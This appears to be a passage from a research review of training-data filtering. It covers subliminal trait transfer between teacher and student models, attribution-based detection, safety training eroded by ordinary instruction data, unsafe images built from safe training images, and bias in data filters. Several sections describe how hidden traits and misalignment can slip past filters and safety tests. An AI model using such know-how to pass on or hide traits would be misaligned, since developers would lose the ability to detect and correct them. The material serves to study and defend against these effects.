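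The prompt used in fine-tuning matters as well. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using different standard prompts unrelated to wolves. The table shows the percentage of the students' answers that mentioned wolves after fine-tuning at rank 32. Before fine-tuning, it was 8.9 per cent.

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with "You are Qwen..." | Tested with no prompt | Tested with "You are ChatGPT..." |
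|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| No prompt | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The very high rates appeared only when the student had the same named prompt in training and testing. Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but a safety test that doesn't use the training prompt could miss a trait that appears in 96 per cent of answers with that prompt.

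Changing the text can also remove the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that earlier studies destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data. But *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, and did so strongly for two of five animals. Both results can be true if the trait depends on which model chose the final wording. In that case, paraphrasing might help only if it is done by a model unrelated to the teacher.

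The word "artifact" is fair for the open models tested so far. The original study found its strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and the word may not apply to those because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Nief and colleagues note that LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services, so an effect that depends on it could still reach many users.

### Tracing a trait to training examples

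If an example's content doesn't reveal the problem, a developer could estimate how training on it would change the model. Data attribution does this by comparing gradients, as meta-reweighting does, but it uses gradients from the unwanted behaviour instead of from trusted examples. A number list scores highly if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient from answering "dog" to a question about favourite animals. The developer can rank the examples by score and remove those with the highest scores.

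Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* They used three models, three animals per model, and three ways of calculating the scores. The best method, EK-FAC, also corrects for the curvature of the loss.

The scoring worked well in some cases. In one Qwen model with a preference for dogs, training on the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest scores produced the same preference as training on the whole dataset. When the same model's preference was for elephants, the scores separated the responsible data less clearly. Scoring whole lists was less reliable than scoring tokens, and EK-FAC's ranking of lists had no measurable effect for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for the differences.

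Another method did better by ignoring the loss on individual tokens where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. But it requires access to several such teachers, which a developer who receives a suspicious dataset is unlikely to have.

Attribution also requires the developer to know which behaviour to look for, as does inoculation prompting. Egan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't. It fine-tunes copies of one model on several different datasets from the same teacher, and looks for a change that is nearly the same in every copy. In the simplest case, where the changes vary independently, it scores each one by

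average size of the change ÷ variance of its size

Suppose one of three datasets is about programming. The change that improves programming has sizes of 10, 1 and 1 in the three copies, while the change that causes a preference for owls has sizes of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. The programming change has an average of 4 and a variance of 18, and the owl change has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.0067. Dividing average by variance gives programming a score of 0.22 and the owl preference a score of about 150.

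The developer can then exaggerate the highest-scoring change to see what it does, and remove it if it is unwanted. Egan and colleagues used this method to recover preferences for particular animals and suppress them with almost no loss of ability on the tasks. But the method always finds some change, which may be harmless. It can also miss a trait that some of the datasets pass on much more strongly than others.

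### Conclusions that no document states

Subliminal learning needs another model as a teacher, but a model can also learn something unwanted by combining facts that people wrote separately. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris, although that fact was not in any training example.

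Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested a different kind of inference. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. In the descriptions, Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then put sample replies in the prompt and asked the model for its name. After German replies, it was more likely to call itself Pangolin. It did poorly with the other two names, and replies with many words that begin with vowels made it less likely to answer "Axolotl".

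In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues fine-tuned models on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. GPT-4o adopted this style more strongly if it had already been trained on the description of Axolotl. Two models can therefore learn different things from the same example, depending on their earlier training.

Training on narrow facts can also change a model's behaviour more broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated bird names from a nineteenth-century book, and the models sometimes behaved as if it were still the nineteenth century.

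A filter for dangerous knowledge may remove the document that states a method but leave the facts from which a model could work it out. These experiments show that such inference is possible, but the models only had to reach conclusions much simpler than a laboratory method. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models evidently could not reconstruct much of the missing biology, though more capable models may infer more.

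### Unsafe pictures from safe images

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how much unsafe output remains when an image generator trains on no images that a filter flags as unsafe. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on different sets of captioned images. The unfiltered set had 7.94 million images, of which a safety classifier flagged 96,000 (1.2 per cent) as unsafe because they showed things like violence, nudity or weapons. Each trained model produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to get unsafe results.

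| Training images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 1.2% unsafe | 20.6% |
| Safe according to one classifier | 16.6% |
| Safe according to all four classifiers tested | 13.6% |
| Real web images, safe according to one classifier | 23.1% |
| Safe according to one classifier, then fine-tuned on other safe images | 25.3% |

Most of the images in these experiments came from other image generators, so the researchers also tried real photographs and other web images, but this raised the rate. Removing every image that the first classifier judged unsafe lowered the rate by only about a fifth. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

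Unsafe images that the filter missed explain little of the remainder. A majority of the other three classifiers judged only 1.0 per cent of the first filtered set to be unsafe. An unsafe share of 1.2 per cent added about 4 points to the output rate, so the missed images might account for about 3 of the remaining 16.6 points. The stricter filter lowered the rate by about the same amount.

Friedrich and colleagues think the model builds unsafe pictures from safe parts. A model that has learned what kitchen knives, frightened faces and red liquid look like from separate pictures could combine them if prompted. The model also relies on a text encoder, an existing model that turns the prompt into numbers, and the image filter had no effect on what that encoder had already learned. Replacing the encoder with one trained to avoid unsafe content lowered the rate from 16.6 to 9.6 per cent.

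The final row of the table comes from fine-tuning on a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers judged entirely safe. The researchers suggest that this made the model better at producing realistic pictures, including unsafe ones. Models trained on unsafe images also became less safe after this fine-tuning, though by a smaller amount, but the filtered model was still the safest.

These rates don't describe ordinary use. With harmless prompts, about 1 per cent of the output was unsafe whatever the training data, which is within the classifier's error. The rates also depend on the classifier used. The filtered model's rate ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent across the four classifiers.

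With training length fixed, the share of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led a generator to produce 20.6 per cent unsafe output when the training set had 7.94 million images, and 26.2 per cent when it had 1 million. Souly and colleagues found that for planted phrases, number mattered more than share. The results probably differ because clean text almost never contains the planted phrases, while safe images keep affecting how a generator responds to most prompts.

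### Ordinary instructions that weaken safety training

Maini and colleagues used harmless mathematics problems to weaken their models' safety training. General collections of instructions and answers can also weaken it, sometimes substantially. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models on 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used instruction datasets, and then measured how often the models complied with direct harmful requests. The last column shows the result when they removed the 20 per cent of examples that their filter scored as riskiest before fine-tuning.

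| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | All examples | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 51.25% |

The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, judging by their internal activity. What changed was a general tendency to comply. Zhang and colleagues measured this tendency with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal. The difference in the model's average activity between the two kinds of answer gives a "compliance direction". The filter then scores each training example:

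risk score = (activity for the training answer − activity for the model's own answer) · compliance direction

An answer gets a high score if it is much more compliant than the one the model would have written, even when the topic is harmless, such as gardening. To save computation, the filter uses the model's activity at the end of the prompt to estimate the model's answer.

The scores separate harmless-looking examples that have very different effects. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest scores, Llama 3 complied with 63.75 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 1.5 per cent for the lowest-scoring examples and 36.75 per cent for random ones. Llama Guard, a classifier that looks for unsafe content, separated the examples less well. Llama 3 complied with 43.75 per cent of the requests after training on the examples Llama Guard ranked riskiest, and 18.75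 per cent after training on those it ranked safest.

Removing a fifth of the data helped in every case, but all six filtered models still complied more often than the originals. With Dolly, they complied with about half of the requests or more. The remaining examples may each make a model slightly more likely to comply, and a filter can't remove all of those without removing most of the dataset.

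### Harm that depends on the model

A list of numbers generated by a copy of Qwen that prefers owls can give another copy of Qwen the same preference but have no effect on an unrelated model. A filter that checks only the list will treat both cases the same, so it must either remove harmless data or let the trait through. Similarly, the effect of an instruction about gardening depends on how readily the model already complies, and the effect of a description of Axolotl depends on what the model trains on next. Because the harm comes from the combination of data, model and training objective, a filter that checks documents one at a time cannot guarantee a harmless model, even if it classifies every document correctly.

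The loss of safety training is the more immediate problem, because it happens with common datasets and without a compromised teacher. The size of the risk from subliminal learning is much less certain. Its effects are large when the student shares the teacher's starting parameters and trains only on the teacher's output. Developers often meet the first condition when they use one version of a model to write training data for the next.

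Most of the follow-up studies tested harmless preferences in models with at most 8 billion parameters. The original study reported that misalignment can also pass between models, but it is unclear how often this would happen in the largest models or when the teacher's text is a small part of the training data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* mentions a report that ordinary language can carry a trait between models with different designs, so avoiding related teachers may not be enough to prevent this.

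A student model may pick up its teacher's hidden trait without training on the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a model with a hidden trait scored a student's own answers, and the student picked up the trait from how those scores ranked the answers. A filter that checked the text would find only the student's own writing.

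## Useful but unusual data that filters remove

Filters also remove useful data by mistake. Unusual data is especially at risk because many filters judge each document by how closely it resembles a reference set or the rest of the corpus. These losses matter because rare kinds of data, such as poems or pages in a minority dialect, can together make up a large share of what a model later has to handle.

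### Why one rare example can matter

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to keep unusual data. Feldman argues that accurate classifiers fit nearly all their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones, because natural data has a long tail of many kinds of example that are each rare but together common. A model may do badly on one of these kinds until it has trained on at least one example of it.

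Suppose a classifier has to decide whether the insect in a photograph is a pest. There are 1,000 rare species, and each appears in 1 of every 10,000 photographs, so together they make up 10 per cent of all photographs. The training set has 10,000 photographs. The chance that a particular rare species appears in exactly one of them is:

10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999^9,999 = 0.368

About 368 species therefore appear once, another 368 never appear, and 264 appear more than once. If the developer discards every photograph whose species appears only once, in case it is a mistake, the classifier has no examples of those 368 species. They make up 368 × 0.0001, or 3.7 per cent, of future photographs, so the rule can add up to 3.7 percentage points to the error rate. The increase will be smaller if the classifier identifies some of these species correctly by chance or because they resemble others.

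The training set might also contain 100 freak pictures, each of a kind that turns up once in 100 million photographs. Learning all 100 would help with only 0.0001 per cent of future photographs. But each of these kinds appears just once in the training set, as do the 368 useful ones, so the developer can't tell the two groups apart by counting. Feldman concludes that a model has to learn both to get close to the lowest possible error.

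The argument holds even when some labels are wrong. If 5 per cent of the 368 photographs are mislabelled, a classifier that learns them all will get 18 species wrong, or 0.18 per cent of future photographs, which is far better than risking errors on 3.7 per cent. With a common species, the classifier can learn the right label from the other photographs, so learning the wrong one has no benefit. Methods that drop examples with a high loss have trouble here because a rare bird and a mislabelled airplane can have the same loss.

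Feldman also calculated the effect for a smoother distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 points above the lowest possible rate. With ten classes, that lowest rate is about 15 per cent. The calculation assumes the model can't work out the answer for a rare kind from the other examples.

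### Removing memorized examples

Feldman measures how much a model depends on a single example with a memorization score:

memorization score = chance of predicting the example's label after training on it − chance after training on the same data without it

If a network labels a photograph correctly 95 per cent of the time when it was in the training set and 20 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the photograph's score is the difference, 0.75. A typical photograph scores near 0, because the network can learn its label from similar photographs.

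Calculating this directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it instead by training 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on the smaller CIFAR-100, each time using a random 70 per cent of the data. For every photograph, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. The photographs with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

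About 32 per cent of ImageNet's training photographs had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized photographs therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though some had wrong labels.

The researchers also looked for memorized training photographs that had a large effect on particular test photographs. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test photographs. For 774 of those photographs, only one training photograph had a large effect. Removing the training photographs in the 1,015 pairs, at most about 2 per cent of the training set, lowered accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent overall and from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent on the 888 affected test photographs.

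This second result probably overstates the value of rare examples. Feldman and Zhang chose the training photographs for their effect on those same test photographs, so the large drop is unsurprising. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or pictures from the same photo session, which a classifier wouldn't usually be given in practice. But more than 80 per cent of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those showed similar objects in separate photographs.

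Later theory supports the basic argument. In *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023), Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues studied a simplified model of film reviews. Most negative reviews in the model contain negative phrases, but a few are full of praise before they condemn the film. The researchers proved that a simple linear classifier can't get these few right. If half of all reviews are negative and 10 per cent of those are of this unusual kind, its error rate is at least about 5 per cent. A more flexible classifier can bring the error rate close to zero by treating the unusual reviews as a separate group, though its advantage shrinks as they become rarer. If a filter deleted the unusual reviews, the flexible classifier would presumably make the same mistakes as the simple one.

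All of this work concerns classifiers. The size of the effect in large language models is much less certain, because repeating Feldman and Zhang's measurements on one would take thousands of pretraining runs.

### Whose text older filters removed

Unusual text often comes from particular groups of people. Three audits have measured which groups lose the most text, but they cover filters that developers described between about 2019 and 2023. Newer classifiers may remove different kinds of text.

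*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examines the blocklist of obscene words used for C4. The list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It removed 7.6 per cent of the documents that had passed C4's other filters, but 21 per cent of the text, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

The researchers estimated each document's dialect with a model based on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of documents classed as African American English and 32 per cent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 per cent for White-aligned English. Only 0.07 per cent of the remaining documents were in African American English by this measure. A model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages, and a document's dialect doesn't prove who wrote it, but the differences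 are very large.

The blocklist removed many documents it was not meant to catch. The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary, and only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. They recommend against using blocklists to build such datasets, because the meaning of a "bad" word depends on who uses it and hateful text often contains no such words.

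Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested a copy of GPT-3's quality classifier on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They matched the schools with census data and estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The average score rose by 1 percentage point when:

- the share of adults with a degree rose by 17 points
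- the share of people living in urban areas rose by 14 points
- the median home value doubled
- the school had four times as many students

These effects are small individually but add up. Suppose one school is in a fully rural county where 20 per cent of adults have degrees and homes cost $150,000, and another is in a fully urban county where the figures are 54 per cent and $600,000. The second school's articles would score about 11 points higher on average. GPT-3's random rule would keep, on average, 0.50 per cent of articles that score 0.20 and 0.89 per cent of those that score 0.31. However, the census and school data explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

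The topic of an article made much more difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, after the researchers accounted for length and the use of words like "I" and "you". Gururangan and colleagues also ran the classifier on about 17,600 news articles and found no significant difference in scores between reliable and unreliable outlets. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, the classifier favoured non-fiction and scored poetry and plays lower than ordinary fan fiction.

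*AboutMe* covers more kinds of people. It used 10.3 million websites that each had a page where the creators described themselves, and extracted their interests, occupations and locations from that page. It then ran ten filters on another page from each site. A classifier like GPT-3's removed 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages when set to remove the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of all pages. When set to keep only the top 10 per cent, it kept 38 per cent of news correspondents' pages.

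Filters meant to keep only English text often gave low scores to English pages from Asia. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to East Asia as one linked to northern Europe. Some of the low-scoring pages included a translation, and others contained names of people and places that the filter misclassified as another language. But the filters did not always favour powerful groups. Individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected, and there was no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores.

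Newer methods can also remove text because it is rare. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that looks up how common each token is in the corpus and discards documents in which the average or spread of these frequencies is far from typical. It takes about a thousandth of the time of perplexity scoring, and models trained on the filtered text did better on average across 20 tests. When the researchers added Chinese text to an English corpus at 1 per cent of its size, the filter marked nearly all the Chinese text as noise. It began to accept the Chinese text once its share passed 20 per cent.

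Seo and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a model can't learn a language from a few stray pages. But the filter responds to the share of Chinese text, and what a model learns also depends on the amount. In a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, 1 per cent is 10 billion tokens, more than the whole 6-billion-token corpus on which they timed their filter.

Sabolčec and colleagues' results are more reassuring about newer multilingual classifiers, because filtering raised the overall score on CulturalBench. But that benchmark tests the finished model's knowledge and doesn't show whose pages the classifier removed.

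### How OpenAI reweighted DALL·E 2's data

A filter can also change how a model represents the people who remain in its data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how, in 2022, the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures before training its image generator. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break the content rules.

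To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator. When asked for "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, while the one trained on filtered data produced almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 per cent and "man" by 6 per cent, which may explain the difference. OpenAI thinks the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

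OpenAI corrected for this with example weights. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers from each, and calculated:

weight = probability of "unfiltered" ÷ probability of "filtered"

OpenAI illustrates the problem with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs, the remaining images are two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. For a dog, the probability of "unfiltered" is (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6, so its weight is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. A cat's weight is 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

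The new classifier must not predict the filter's decisions too accurately. If it learned exactly which images the filter removes, it would classify every remaining image as one that passes and give them all the same weight. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that picks up only broad categories.

With the weights, the reductions for "man" and "woman" shrank to 1 per cent and −1 per cent (a slight increase). OpenAI counted each caption according to its image's weight, so this result is partly a check on the arithmetic. But OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, and the model's pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's in the biased cases OpenAI had found. The method aims only to undo the filter's effect, so any bias in the original data remains.

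### When toxic text makes toxicity easier to remove

Even offensive text can be useful for training a model that shouldn't produce it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum where abuse is common. They kept the amount of C4 the same and varied the amount of 4chan text so that it made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the total.

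They then tried several ways to make the finished models less toxic, including DPO, a form of preference training, and steering a model's internal activity away from toxic text as it writes. The table shows how toxic the models' text was on ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the models' loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

| | C4 only: toxicity | C4 only: loss | With 10% 4chan: toxicity | With 10% 4chan: loss |
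|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 2.73 |

The model trained partly on 4chan posts was more toxic than the C4 model before treatment but less toxic afterwards. With weak steering, it was less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text than the C4 model was with medium steering. Strong steering almost eliminated toxic text but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Among the steered models, the best had 10 per cent 4chan posts in its training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on instructions showed the same pattern, but the benefit was under 2 points.

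Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity with the same internal activity as unrelated subjects, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those subjects. They think more toxic examples would let the model represent toxicity separately. One result supports this view: simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity recognised toxic text slightly better when 4chan posts made up 25 per cent of the model's training data.

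The models were very small by current standards and trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, so the best share of 4chan posts for a large model could be very different. The models trained with 4chan posts also saw more text overall than those trained without them. Software rated the toxicity, and such software can be biased against African American English.

Like labels, this approach is poorly suited to weapons instructions and to open-weight models, whose users can leave out the steering and get the more toxic version.

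### Ways to lose less useful data

A developer can set a separate threshold for each kind of text. Suppose a crawl has 1,000,000 news pages and 10,000 poems, and the classifier gives poems low scores. A single threshold that keeps the top 10 per cent might keep 100,900 news pages and 100 poems. Separate thresholds would keep 100,000 news pages and 1,000 poems, so 900 more poems would replace 900 news pages that scored higher. The developer first has to sort the text reliably, which is harder for dialects than for poems. If the filter is meant to remove abuse, a more lenient threshold for one dialect would also let through more abusive text in that dialect.

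Random retention, as in GPT-3's filter, works well for kinds of text with many documents. If a filter rejects all 100 documents on a subject but keeps a random 10 per cent of what it rejects, at least one will almost certainly remain. It helps much less with the insect species that have one photograph each. Keeping 10 per cent of those photographs would save about 37 of the 368 species and reduce the possible loss only from 3.7 to 3.3 per cent. Random retention also keeps 10 per cent of the spam or whatever else the filter was meant to remove.

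Reweighting takes little computation, but it can't bring back a group that the filter removed completely. If only a few examples of a group remain, they need very large weights. OpenAI says that doubling an image's weight is equivalent to repeating the image, and it found that DALL·E 2's predecessors sometimes copied images that had many near-duplicates in the training data. Very large weights might cause similar copying.

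People can judge context better than a blocklist, but they can't check everything. In the earlier example, a filter for dangerous documents flagged about 5 million harmless ones. At one minute each, checking those would take one person about 42 years of full-time work. OpenAI instead used people to improve its classifiers. It started with a few hundred examples of each category. People then labeled images the classifier had flagged, often wrongly, and images similar to ones it had missed.

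Rewriting a document preserves more of it than deleting it does, as in Maini and colleagues' experiments with harmful web text. However, it requires running a language model on each document, and the model may introduce errors. If the error concerns a rare fact, the corpus may contain no other document that corrects it. Rewriting a page of African American English as standard prose may preserve the facts, but a model trained on the new version can't learn the dialect from it.
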